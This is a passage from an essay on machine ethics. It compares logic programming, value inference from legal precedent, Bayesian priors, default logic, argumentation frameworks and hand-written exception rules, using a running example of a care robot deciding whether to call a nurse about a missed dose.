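Third, it ranks the remaining scenarios by the number of deaths and keeps the best. Hank throws the switch. Ian can only watch.

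| Case | What acting would do | Left after the constraint | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Divert the trolley towards a man on a side track | Act or watch | Act |
| Footbridge | Shove a heavy man in front of the trolley | Watch | Watch |
| Loop track | Divert the trolley onto a loop where a man's body slows it | Watch | Watch |
| Man in front | Divert the trolley into a heavy object with a man in front of it | Act or watch | Act |
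| Drop man | Drop a heavy man from a bridge into its path | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse bridge | Collapse a bridge, with a man on it, into its path | Act or watch | Act |

These choices match the judgments that most people gave in psychological experiments. The program works out what follows from each action, which scenarios are permitted and which of those has the fewest deaths. But Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote the ban on intentional killing, the preference for fewer deaths and the test for intention themselves. The footbridge program counts a killing as intentional if the thing that stops the trolley is human. In the bystander program, they simply labelled the killing unintentional.

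A variant of the footbridge case exposes a weakness in the ranking rule. Either a man or a rock is next to Ian, and the program must find the right action for each possibility. The original rule discards any scenario with five deaths if another scenario has fewer. So when the man is there, it would reject watching because shoving the rock would save more lives, even though there is no rock in that situation. Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced the rule with one that discards scenarios in which five people die while a rock is within reach. The new rule gives the intended answers, but nobody would propose it as a general ethical principle.

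Saptawijaya and Pereira's later system, QUALM, derives the distinction between means and side effects from a counterfactual test. A harm is a means if the goal would have failed without it, and the doctrine of double effect then forbids the action. They apply the test to a case in which a trolley is heading towards five people and an agent can divert it onto a side track where a man is standing. In fog, the side track looks straight. The agent may divert the trolley, because the five would survive even if it missed the man. When the fog lifts, the agent sees that the track loops back towards the five. Diverting the trolley is now forbidden, because only the man's body would stop it from reaching them.

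This removes one hand-written label, but the designers still decide that using a death as a means is wrong. They could instead adopt the principle of triple effect, proposed by the philosopher Frances Kamm, by changing the program's definition of intentional killing. This principle permits diverting the trolley in the loop case, since the agent acts *because* the trolley will hit the man, not *in order* that it should hit him. In *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira (2015) say that they leave new moral theories to philosophers and psychologists and take existing ones "off-the-shelf".

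When hand-written rules conflict, the search may find no action that satisfies them all. In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics* (Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2015), a robot has to rescue a princess by fighting either a giant spider or a human ninja. It will fight only if its survival score is above 0.6. The score is 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja, so it can fight only the ninja. The princess then forbids it to kill a human. No action satisfies both rules, so the robot gives up. When she tells it to save her whatever the risk, it fights the spider and loses.

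The care robot could use this kind of search to find an alternative to calling a nurse. Suppose its goal in case B is that the patient takes the missed dose, and a constraint forbids it from breaking its promise. If reminding the patient is one of its abducibles and would work, it is a solution. If reminders have already failed, no solution is left, and the robot needs a way to decide whether it should break its promise.

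### From verdicts to values

Some philosophers want abduction to supply the values too. Sans Pinillos warns in *Apuntes sobre los aspectos de valor prescriptivo del razonamiento abductivo* that exchanges between people and machines may contain value judgments, and that overlooking them can lead to serious injustice. Sans Pinillos and a colleague had proposed abduction in 2019 as a systematic way to assign values to possibilities and generate ethical rules for autonomous systems.

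They proposed this in response to methods based on preference statistics, such as MIT's Moral Machine, which collected people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars so that designers could apply the common intuitions. They argued that such methods are too limited to provide the ethical framework needed for automated decisions about jobs, loans and parole.

The robot's problem shows one such limit. If 70 per cent of nurses would call in case B, a program that copies the majority will call, but it won't have learned whether those nurses gave little weight to the promise or a lot to the missed dose, which matters for the next patient. However, abduction starts from the same judgments, so it would pick up the nurses' shared errors, as learned weights do.

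Researchers in AI and law have worked out in detail how to infer values from verdicts. In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, Bench-Capon and Sartor (2003) treat reasoning from precedent as building a theory that explains past decisions. As in the reason model, each factor favours one side, but they also link each factor to the value that a decision for that side would promote. When a court decides between conflicting factors, the theory must rank the winning factors above the losing ones to explain the decision. From this ranking, Bench-Capon and Sartor abduce a preference for the values linked to the winning factors.

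Bench-Capon and Sartor illustrate the method with three old cases about hunting. In *Pierson v Post*, a man was chasing a fox on open land when someone else killed it and took it away. He sued and lost. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, a man made his living by luring ducks to his own pond, and a neighbour maliciously scared them off with guns. The pond owner won. In *Young v Hitchens*, a commercial fisherman was closing his nets when a rival sped into the gap and caught the fish. They ask how someone could have argued about this last case before the court decided it.

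None of the three plaintiffs had caught the animals, which favours the defendants because a clear rule about possession discourages litigation. Earning a living favours whoever is doing so, because the law should protect productive work. Being on one's own land favours the landowner, because deciding for the landowner promotes the enjoyment of property.

The fisherman can argue that in *Keeble*, productive work outranked avoiding litigation. This explains why the pond owner won, and it implies that the fisherman should win too. The rival can answer that the pond owner won because he was both earning his living and on his own land. This explains *Keeble* equally well but does not settle *Young*, since the fisherman was at sea. To win, the rival would have to add that avoiding litigation outranks productive work. Bench-Capon and Sartor call such a preference arbitrary, because it explains no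 precedent and is added only to produce the result the rival wants.

The rival has a better argument. He can accept the fisherman's reading of *Keeble* and point out that he too was earning a living. A decision for either man would then promote productive work, but only a decision for the rival would also avoid litigation. The judges in *Young*, who found for the rival, seem to have reasoned this way. No precedent establishes that promoting two values is better than promoting only one of them, but the assumption is plausible. Bench-Capon and Sartor decline to make it a general rule, because two values can interfere with each other.

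Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest four considerations for choosing between theories. A better theory explains more precedents, contains no contradictory preferences, needs fewer arbitrary ones and is simpler, meaning that it has fewer factors. Simplicity conflicts with safety, since an opponent can bring up any factor that a theory has left out. They would include a factor if past decisions relied on it and leave it out if it played no part in them.

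*An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2005) describes CATE, an editor that helps a user build such a theory and turns it into executable code. The user still chooses what goes into the theory. *Reasoning With Legal Cases as Theory Construction* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2003) reports experiments on American trade secrets cases that compared simple, safe and value-driven ways of building theories.

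### Three explanations of the robot's record

Applied to the care robot, the method produces at least three theories. Each explains both verdicts, and each treats case B differently.

| Theory | Preferences it takes from the verdicts | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the missed dose and the refusal matter | The missed dose outweighs the refusal | Call |
| All four factors matter, and each serves a different value | Health outweighs autonomy; autonomy and trust together outweigh safety | Open |
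| All four factors matter, and the missed dose and confusion both concern health | Health outweighs autonomy; autonomy and trust together outweigh health | Do not call |

The theory in the first row is the simplest. It explains case 2 without mentioning the promise or the confusion, because that patient had refused and had not missed a dose. But the people who decided case 2 cited the promise as part of their reason, so by Bench-Capon and Sartor's standard the theory should include the promise.

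The last theory settles B, which the reason model leaves open. Case 2 ranks autonomy and trust together above the value that confusion threatens. If a missed dose threatens the same value, the ranking also applies to B. The main attraction of reasoning about values is that a verdict about one fact can guide decisions about another. This is also risky here, because the model records which value a factor promotes but not how much is at stake, so it treats a missed dose of heart medicine like mild confusion. A designer who assigned confusion to "safety" instead of "health" would leave B open again.

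A reasoner can complete the theory that leaves B open by adding either of two hypotheses. The first is that harm from a missed dose outweighs everything against calling. The second is that this harm outweighs a refusal but not a refusal plus a promise. Both agree with case 1, and neither affects case 2, where nobody had missed a dose. Both hypotheses therefore fit the same verdicts, as many different weights do, and each is arbitrary in Bench-Capon and Sartor's sense. The reasoner has to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity or how plausible each seemed beforehand.

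### Putting probabilities on values

Bayesian inference makes the role of prior plausibility explicit. For a hypothesis *V* about someone's values and a record *D* of their verdicts,

P(*V* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *V*) × P(*V*).

The first factor on the right measures how well the values predict the verdicts, and the second is the prior, the hypothesis's probability before anyone looked at the verdicts. The two hypotheses about case B predict the verdicts in cases 1 and 2 equally well, so if the first hypothesis was twice as probable as the second before, it is still twice as probable afterwards.

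A numerical example shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose the robot's designer assumes that the weight of each consideration is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Once the designer discards every combination of weights that contradicts case 1 or case 2, the probability that a missed dose outweighs the refusal and the promise together is about 22 per cent. Another designer, who thinks a missed dose can do far more damage than the rest, lets its weight go up to 3. With the same two verdicts, this designer gets a probability of about 78 per cent.

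A prior can be learned from other people's judgments instead of guessed by a designer. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how people learn to trade off the interests of different individuals by inferring the values behind others' actions and judgments. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) extends their framework to dilemmas with two options. It represents a person's values as weights and treats each person as a member of a group with similar weights. What the model learns about the group then serves as a prior for an individual who has made few judgments. A hospital could similarly use verdicts from other wards to better estimate what this ward's nurses value, provided that they resemble their colleagues elsewhere.

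These models come from psychology and have not been combined with Bench-Capon and Sartor's theory construction. Most Bayesian work on law addresses other questions. *A Bayesian model of legal syllogistic reasoning* (Constant, 2023) models how lawyers infer which rule applies to the facts. *A Bayesian View of the Result Model* (Morello and Ciabattoni, 2025) estimates how far to trust each precedent when precedents conflict. For each precedent, it counts the other cases that should have followed it a fortiori and how many did, then in effect applies Laplace's rule to those counts.

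*The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025) tested this idea on 201 American court decisions about whether police had grounds to detain a driver on suspicion of carrying drugs. On a measure that weights both outcomes equally, with 1 as a perfect score, the paper's best method scored 0.754 and a standard machine-learning program scored 0.740. A plain majority vote of the applicable precedents scored 0.751, so learning how reliable each precedent was added very little. These methods can also show which precedents led to a prediction, but they do not identify the values behind those precedents.

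### Is the best explanation morally right?

Michelon observes in *The Inference to the Best Legal Explanation* that courts use inference to the best explanation in many contexts. In law, the method has a fairly clear target. Bench-Capon and Sartor assume that a community shares priorities among values and that judges articulate them. Someone who thinks the priorities are wrong has to argue about politics or general morality, which precedent cannot settle. It is harder to set aside whether the priorities are right when a machine is supposed to act well.

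Verdicts can have explanations that do not justify them. Perhaps the people who decided case 1 called the nurse because the hospital had just lost a lawsuit over a missed dose. Gilbert Harman made a more general version of this point in the 1970s. When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, the observation is evidence of a particle because the particle helps to explain it. Harman argued that we can explain why someone judges an act wrong by that person's psychology and upbringing alone, without assuming that the act is wrong. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts can be part of good explanations, as when we explain a tyrant's actions by his depravity.

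Even if Sturgeon is right, a robot would need reason to think that moral facts help explain its teachers' verdicts. Two verdicts from one ward provide almost no evidence of this. Agreement among people with different training and incentives would provide some, because a lawsuit at one hospital could not explain it.

Preferring simpler hypotheses makes sense when predicting what nurses will decide, because a complicated hypothesis can fit coincidences in the record that will not recur. But simplicity supports a conclusion about what nurses ought to decide only if morality itself is simple, which moral philosophers dispute. A theory with one basic value is simpler than Ross's list of duties, but few of Ross's followers would give up the list for that reason. They would say the simpler theory gets particular cases wrong.

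What counts as simple also depends on vocabulary. "Harm outweighs everything against calling" sounds simpler than its rival, which contains an exception. But suppose the hospital uses "confidence" to mean that a patient has both refused and received a promise. The rival then becomes "harm outweighs refusal, and confidence outweighs harm", which has no exception, although the facts about the patients are the same.

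Finally, the best explanation on a list may still be a poor one. If designers never considered that a patient might have admitted missing the dose only because of the promise, comparing their hypotheses will not reveal that possibility. Defenders of inference to the best explanation sometimes answer that they mean the best *available* explanation, but *Arguments against the validity of the inference to the best viable explanation* argues that this makes the problem worse. It also denies that such inference is the same as abduction. Some critics doubt that a machine could carry out abduction at all.

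I think explanatory virtues can give a robot good reason to believe that its teachers hold certain values, but much weaker reason to believe that those values are correct. In case B, they do not give it good reason to believe even the claim about its teachers, because the simpler hypothesis has only simplicity in its favour and the record contains only two verdicts.

### How hard the search is

A program with *n* hypotheses has 2^*n* possible sets of hypotheses to consider, or about a million for *n* = 20. The rules and constraints determine how much of this search it can avoid.

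If the background contains only simple if-then rules without negation, the program can test any one set of hypotheses quickly by applying the rules until nothing new follows. If there are also no constraints, it can find an explanation quickly by assuming every hypothesis at once, because a goal that does not follow from all of them does not follow from any selection. The resulting explanation may include far more hypotheses than necessary.

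Constraints rule out that shortcut and make the problem NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The problem is this hard because it can encode a standard logic puzzle, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of statements satisfies a set of conditions, such as "the first is true or the third is false". An abductive program can represent the puzzle with two hypotheses for each statement, one that it is true and one that it is false, and a constraint against assuming both. Each condition follows from any hypothesis that satisfies it, and the goal is to satisfy them all, so an explanation exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

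If the background can contain any statement of propositional logic, even testing a single set of hypotheses is hard. Deciding whether an explanation exists is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. These results concern the worst case. The trolley programs, which have two or three actions each, finish easily.

Ten values can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, but a program need not try them all to find a ranking that fits a set of judgments. Suppose that the highest-ranked value at stake decides each case, and that in any one case each value favours only one side. The program can put first any value that has never been on the losing side, remove the cases that this value explains, and repeat with the remaining values and cases. If every remaining value is on the losing side of some remaining case, no ranking fits all the judgments. The program might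 then look for the ranking with the fewest exceptions, as it would have to with nurses who disagree, but that problem is NP-hard even when each case involves only two values, one on each side.

A ranking of single values also cannot express the hypothesis that a refusal and a promise together outweigh a missed dose, although neither does alone. To express it, the robot has to rank sets of values, and ten values form 1,023 non-empty sets.

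## The case for rules with exceptions

A hospital that used learned weights or inferred values would have to trust a ranking that nobody had written down. Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic-based AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wants people to choose the ethical code first. A robot would then do only what it can prove the code permits.

### Acting only on proof

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) describes the procedure in general terms. People first select an ethical code, which can follow any ethical theory or combine several, such as utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and duty-based rules for mercy killing. They then translate the code into a deontic logic, a formal logic for stating what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. They add general truths, such as how events follow one another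 in time, and particular facts, such as the hospital's floor plan. Before every significant action, the robot must prove from all these statements that the action is permissible. If the logic can't settle a question, a person takes over, using software that queries automated theorem provers.

The main argument for this procedure is that it gives stronger grounds for trust than testing does. A robot that has passed every test may still fail the next one, but a proof that it will comply with the code guarantees compliance as long as the premises are true. Bringsjord and colleagues also want proofs that people can follow. They therefore reject resolution, a technique that suits computers but baffles most readers, in favour of natural deduction, in which the reasoner supposes something and works out the consequences. *Strength Factors* (2017) reports that the group later automated the principle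 of double effect in a calculus of this type.

Readable proofs also make responsibility clearer. If the robot calls a nurse against a patient's wishes, the family can find the premise that led to the call and ask whoever approved that premise to defend it. With learned weights, they might find only that the missed dose had a weight of 3, which the program set to fit some earlier verdicts. But a proof can reach a wrong conclusion if a premise is false, and some premises come from the robot's sensors. If a sensor wrongly records that the patient took the dose, the robot can prove that it need not call.

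Conflicting obligations cause a deeper problem. Bringsjord and colleagues require the robot to do everything the code makes obligatory, "subject to ties and conflicts", but a conflict can break an ordinary deontic logic. Nair and Horty show how, using two principles that seem harmless. The first is that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. The second is that if you ought to do each of two compatible things, you ought to do both.

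Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. If you meet him, it is true that you either meet him or throw him into a canal, so you ought to do one or the other. That obligation is compatible with your obligation not to meet him, so you ought to fulfil both. The only way to do that is to throw him into the canal, so you ought to throw him in. By the same steps, a care robot with strict rules about missed doses and promises could prove in case B that it ought to turn off the patient's heating.

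Some logicians respond by denying that obligations can ever conflict. But reasons do conflict, and the same derivation works for them. Horty avoids the derivation by taking the reasons as given, without deriving new ones from them, and using his logic to determine which actions they support.

### Default rules with priorities

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and a 2012 book of the same name, Horty represents reasons as default rules, which exceptions or stronger rules can block. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default is that if Nixon is a Quaker, he is a pacifist, and another is that if he is a Republican, he isn't. If neither rule has priority, there are two acceptable sets of conclusions, called extensions. If the Quaker rule has priority, the only extension is the one in which Nixon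 is a pacifist.

To build an extension, the reasoner looks for a set of rules that contains every rule meeting three conditions, and no others:

- the rule's reason holds;
- its conclusion does not contradict what the set supports;
- no stronger rule whose reason also holds supports the opposite.

The extension consists of the facts, the conclusions of these rules and everything that can be deduced from them. Anyone can check it line by line, like one of Bringsjord's proofs, although a new fact may change which rules belong in the set.

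The care robot needs four default rules, one for each factor. Case 1 supports ranking the missed-dose rule above the refusal rule. In case B the patient isn't confused, so only three rules apply. The refusal rule fails the third condition because the missed-dose rule is stronger. The missed-dose rule and the promise rule aren't ranked against each other, so each forms an acceptable set by itself. In one extension the robot calls because of the missed dose, and in the other the promise keeps it from calling.

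The robot's next action depends on its policy for multiple extensions. Under a cautious policy, it accepts only the conclusions that appear in all of them. In case B it then has no conclusion about calling, so the designers must add a fallback. If the fallback is to do nothing, the patient gets no nurse, which many people would consider unsafe. A better fallback might be to ask a remote supervisor who can answer without learning which patient is involved. Under a permissive policy, the robot may act on any extension. It can justify either choice with a valid derivation, but two identical robots could treat two identical patients differently.

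The four rules do less well on case 2. Nobody has ranked confusion against the refusal or the promise, so the robot may call or not call, although people decided that it should not. Ranking the promise above confusion would produce that decision, but the people who decided the case cited the promise and the refusal together. The designers would do better to add a fifth rule, under which a refusal and a promise together are a reason not to call, and rank it above the confusion rule. The rules would still not settle case B, because nobody has ranked the fifth rule against the missed-dose rule.

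Nair and Horty explain why designers can't calculate such a rule from the others. Max finds a relative's wedding too inconvenient to attend just to see one aunt, but worth attending to see two. If he ranked his reasons one by one, he would stay home even when both aunts were going, because the inconvenience outweighs seeing either one. Adding numerical weights would solve this, but reasons don't always add up. Two symptoms may each suggest a disease that a certain drug treats, but together suggest a different disease for which the drug is wrong. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of how reasons combine, so people who write rules have to think about the important combinations themselves.

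Reasons can also justify the priority of one rule over another. A rule about penguins takes priority over a rule about birds because it is more specific, and a colonel's order takes priority over a major's because of rank. In Horty's theory, further default rules can establish such rankings. A hospital could write a rule that promises made without a nurse's approval rank below a patient's health. Under that rule, if the robot had made its promise without approval, it would have to call in case B. Other reasons may be impossible to rank. Nair and Horty cite Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. A partial ordering can leave such a conflict unresolved, whereas a list of weights always ranks one option higher or makes them equal.

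### Arguments that attack one another

Formal argumentation represents conflicts as a network. In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) set out the standard definitions, which come from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. A framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which attack which. A selection of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. A selection defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A conflict-free selection is stable if it attacks every argument outside it.

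In case B, the missed dose is an argument for calling (H), the refusal is an argument against calling (R), and the promise is another argument against calling (P). H has priority over R, so H attacks R but R does not attack H. H and P attack each other. There are two stable selections, {H} and {R, P}.

The two outcomes match those of default logic, but the reasons differ slightly. In the argumentation framework, P attacks H, the only attacker of R, so the refusal counts again whenever the promise prevails. In Horty's logic, the missed-dose rule still blocks the refusal rule in the extension where the robot does not call. If the robot explained to the patient why it hadn't called, it would therefore mention the refusal under the argumentation framework but not under Horty's logic.

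A cautious robot can use what Dung called the grounded extension. The robot first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then adds those that they defend, and repeats this until it finds no more. In case B every argument has an attacker, so the robot accepts none. Suppose the patient's daughter says the robot may ignore its promise. Her permission is an argument against P that nothing attacks, and it defends H, so the robot calls. If the hospital's records then show that the daughter has no authority to speak for the patient, this defeats her permission and leaves case B undecided again. At each stage the robot can identify the attack that changed the result.

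Baldi and colleagues add weights to help with unresolved conflicts. They build arguments from fixed rules and assumptions that the reasoner may give up. In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. The assumptions are two principles, respecting the patient's autonomy and acting for the patient's good. Giving the medicine despite the refusal contradicts the first, and withholding it despite the risk contradicts the second. Without weights, there are two stable selections, each keeping one principle.

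The weights are attached to the facts, not the principles. The risk of harm has weight 7, and the refusal has weight 9 because the patient is very reluctant. Each attack is only as strong as the weakest fact behind it, so both attacks have strength 7. The user sets an inconsistency budget, which is the strongest attack the program may ignore. With a budget of 7, the program may ignore both attacks, which allows a third stable selection that keeps both principles. This selection supports both giving the medicine, with weight 7, and withholding it, with weight 9. Baldi and colleagues treat the difference as a slight recommendation to withhold the medicine, but a human operator may override it.

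That recommendation depends on comparing risk with reluctance, but nothing in the logic puts them on a common scale. It also depends on which risk figure is used. Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 0.7 for a patient with readings of 0.9 for severity of illness and 0.8 for reduced mental capacity, but earlier in the paper they give a risk of 0.95 for the same readings. With that figure, the slight recommendation would be to give the medicine. Reduced capacity also affects only the risk and does not weaken the refusal. A nurse can still see the numbers and object to them, which suits the aim of Baldi and colleagues, who want the program to lay out the conflict and leave the decision to a person.

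### "Do this unless" rules for care robots

A hospital also needs a way to turn words like "autonomy" into rules that a robot can follow. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a five-stage method and illustrates it with a robot that helps someone dress at home.

1. Users, carers, lawyers, engineers and others identify the principles that matter, such as autonomy and privacy.
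2. They connect each principle to something that the robot can detect or do, and write preliminary rules. The user's spoken assent, for example, stands in for autonomy.
3. They look for ways in which each rule could threaten another principle.
4. They decide, where they can, which principle matters more in that setting.
5. They write the decision into the rule as an exception and check the longer rule for new problems.

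One preliminary rule is that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. This threatens privacy if the user is undressed, so the group adds an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But a user whose robot disobeys may become very upset, so the group adds that the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed. A further exception could cover an undressed user at night with the lights off. Townsend and colleagues don't expect anyone to list every exception. They would stop adding exceptions when another round no longer added confidence, and they accept that people may have to live with some moral conflicts.

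*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the general form of these rules: when *C*₀ then *O*₀, unless *C*₁ in which case *O*₁, unless *C*₂ in which case *O*₂. If several exceptions hold, the last one in the rule prevails. Some earlier formalisations treated "unless" as an "or" that allows both sides to be true. On that reading, a robot obeys "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" even if it opens them and exposes an undressed user to the street. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by replacing "unless" with an explicit if-then-else structure.

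Once the rules are in a formal language, a computer can check them for conflicts before the robot is used with patients. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, do this for a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule tells the robot to call emergency support when it finds the user on the floor. If the user does not assent, the robot is banned from calling for the next several minutes. Another rule tells it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Using an automated checker, they found that the rules conflict if the alarm sounds soon after the user has fallen and declined help. They suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot time to meet the two-minute deadline.

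Few people would spot this conflict by reading the rules, and a robot that had learned from past cases might reveal it only in a real fire. The repair makes the rules consistent, but it may not be the best one. Someone lying on the floor near a fire could lose a minute that an exception for smoke alarms would have saved. A second tool, which examines the rules as a set, found the rule about falls too restrictive for the robot's purpose. As written, the rule would also stop the robot from calling for help when the user is unconscious and cannot assent.

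People who wrote a rule of this kind for missed doses would have to decide case B in advance. They might tell the robot to call the nurse unless it has promised the patient privacy. If it has, it would remind the patient instead, unless the illness is life-threatening, in which case it would still call. The hospital would then know what the robot will do and who chose it. The people writing the rule would still have to make that choice themselves. Townsend and colleagues hold that applying a principle always involves judgment, and that consulting the people affected gives the result legitimacy even if they still disagree.

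### Does a good analogy hide a rule?

Some defenders of deduction hold that analogy was never an alternative to rules. On this deductivist view, anyone who argues from one case to another relies on an unstated general principle, and the argument becomes deductive as soon as someone states it. The philosopher Trudy Govier, in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, sets out the reconstruction in order to reject it:

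1. Case *x* has features *a*, *b* and *c*.
2. Case *y* has features *a*, *b* and *c*.
3. Case *x* is of type *e*.
4. Unstated premise: everything with features *a*, *b* and *c* is of type *e*.
5. Therefore case *y* is of type *e*.

The conclusion now follows from lines 2 and 4 alone, so case *x* is redundant and the argument is no longer an analogy. Some textbook authors, including Susan Stebbing and Monroe Beardsley, have taken seriously the idea that the first case only reminds us of the general truth. Govier replies that people usually argue by analogy because they don't know the general truth. Marcello Guarini also defended reading such analogies as non-deductive arguments in a 2004 article.

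Govier draws on the British philosopher John Wisdom, who argued in lectures in 1957 that case-by-case reasoning is more basic than deduction or induction. Before people can apply a rule about negligence, they have to recognise negligence, and if someone disputes that a case is negligent, they can only compare it with clear instances. Renford Bambrough, who defended Wisdom's view, added that a universal rule cannot be the fundamental ground for a verdict on one of its instances, because the rule already contains that verdict.

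Some philosophers treat analogy as a separate kind of argument without going as far as Wisdom. W. H. Shaw and L. R. Ashley accept that people can reasonably compare two cases without knowing a general principle, but think people ultimately need a theory to determine which similarities are relevant. Stephen Barker, who attended Wisdom's lectures, suggested that cases and principles might each give us grounds to revise the other. John Rawls later made a similar idea famous as "reflective equilibrium".

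In 1971 Carl Wellman described conductive argument, in which separate reasons support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. This is another form of argument that is neither deductive nor inductive, and it involves no comparison of cases. For instance, you ought to take your son to the cinema because you promised, the film is good and you have nothing better to do. If the film turns out to be bad, the other two reasons still count. Someone making a conductive argument can also acknowledge reasons against the conclusion and maintain that the reasons for it outweigh them, as in "Call the nurse, because the patient has missed a dose, although the patient refuses". Default rules with priorities formalise much of this reasoning, so someone can favour explicit rules without being a deductivist.

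Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion tests both sides of the dispute. A woman unexpectedly finds herself connected to a dying violinist, who needs her body to stay alive. Thomson argued that she has no obligation to stay connected, and that a woman with an unwanted pregnancy is in a relevantly similar position. A deductivist has to say which principle this relies on, and at least three fit the violinist:

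- nobody has to let another person use their body to stay alive;
- nobody has to do so without having agreed to it;
- nobody has to do so unless their own voluntary act led to the other's need.

The first principle covers every pregnancy, the second covers any that the woman did not agree to, and the third might cover only those that result from rape. A person can be certain about the violinist case and unsure about all three principles, which supports Govier. The deductive version would not persuade such a person, because accepting any of the principles already means taking a position on abortion.

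But the list also helps the deductivist. Critics of Thomson object that the woman in the story was connected to the violinist against her will, while most pregnant women did not become pregnant against theirs. The three principles make clear what this objection is about, and anyone who defends the analogy has to say whether the difference matters. Govier would look for a third case, such as one in which the woman volunteered to support the violinist and now wants to leave. If leaving seems wrong, then her lack of consent mattered in the original story, and the analogy extends only to pregnancies that also began without consent. The people arguing would then have a general principle, but one they had learned from the cases.

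The reason model offers a compromise for machines. Its one general premise is that a new decision must respect the rankings in earlier ones, so the moral content stays in the cases. The robot can deduce from this premise and the two decided cases that it must call in case A. The premise is too weak to produce a verdict in case B. A deductivist could add a stronger premise, such as that a missed dose always justifies a call, but would then be deciding the case rather than inferring the answer from earlier ones.

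## Whether decided cases can show a machine what matters morally

Every method described so far starts from the same four facts about the care robot's patients. Somebody chose to record the missed dose, the confusion, the refusal and the promise, and left out the patient's age, the time of day and the name of the nurse on duty. Most of the methods also take the verdicts in cases 1 and 2 as correct. A critic can accept everything that follows from such a record and still doubt that it contains the right facts, or that a robot should follow the people who decided the cases.

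### Finding the facts that count

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, a difficulty in reasoning about actions by deduction. If a robot moves a cup, its program needs a statement that the cup is now somewhere else. It also needs statements that the walls have kept their colour, that the door is still shut, and so on for everything the move did not affect. Logicians have largely dealt with this narrow form of the problem, for example with a default rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

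Philosophers use the same name for the wider problem of how a reasoner can find the few facts that bear on a decision without examining all the others. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build another robot to work out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off when this robot has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers tell the next robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits still, identifying thousands of them to ignore.

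A moral reasoner has to find the facts that bear on what it ought to do, and almost any fact could be one of them. If a doctor had cancelled the dose on the morning of case 1, missing it would have been no reason to call a nurse. The people who decided the case did not mention that the prescription was still valid, because it never occurred to them that it might not be. The robot can learn from their stated reason which fact persuaded them, but not which other facts had to be true for that fact to be a reason.

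Verdicts without reasons are an even poorer guide. Suppose the hospital also records forty irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as whether the bed is by a window, and each is as likely to be true as false. If two cases have opposite verdicts, about twenty of these facts will differ between them by chance, and a program might learn to call nurses only to patients by the window. For *m* cases that include both verdicts, the probability that an irrelevant fact separates the verdicts perfectly is 2^(1−*m*). With ten cases, the expected number of misleading facts falls from twenty to less than 0.1.

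Adding more cases therefore removes coincidental patterns, but not misleading patterns that have a cause, such as nurses deciding against a call whenever the ward is short of staff. It also cannot show that a fact matters if nobody recorded it.

### Reasons that depend on context

A complete list of relevant facts would still not be enough if Dancy's holism is correct. He argues that a feature that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it.

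*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a set of notes for a Harvard seminar, collects some of Dancy's examples. If you borrow a book from someone, you normally have a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from the library. A promise normally gives you a reason to keep it, but not if you made it under duress. The pleasure an action would bring usually counts in its favour, but a child's pleasure in squashing worms counts against squashing them.

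Dancy also argues from reasons outside morality. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe that it is red. If you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same experience is a reason to believe that it isn't. Dancy says that nobody denies holism about reasons for belief, and finds it incredible that moral reasons would have a different logic. The seminar notes dispute the claim that nobody denies it. Some philosophers would say that the experience is still a reason to believe that the thing is red, but that your knowledge of the drug is an additional reason that outweighs it.

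Holism conflicts with the reason model of precedent, in which a factor always favours the same side. Suppose the care robot's patient asked for privacy only because a son who bullies her was standing by the bed. The robot's promise may then be no reason to keep quiet, and her request may even be a reason to call someone.

A defender of fixed factors can reply that Dancy describes only part of each reason. The full reason for returning the book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, and the full reason for keeping a promise is that you made it freely. Stated fully, these reasons always count the same way. The robot's designers could likewise replace *p* with "the patient freely asked for privacy and the robot promised it". But the people who decided case 2 used the old *p*, so the designers would have to find out whether that patient had asked freely. If nobody knows, the case no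 longer shows how much the new factor matters.

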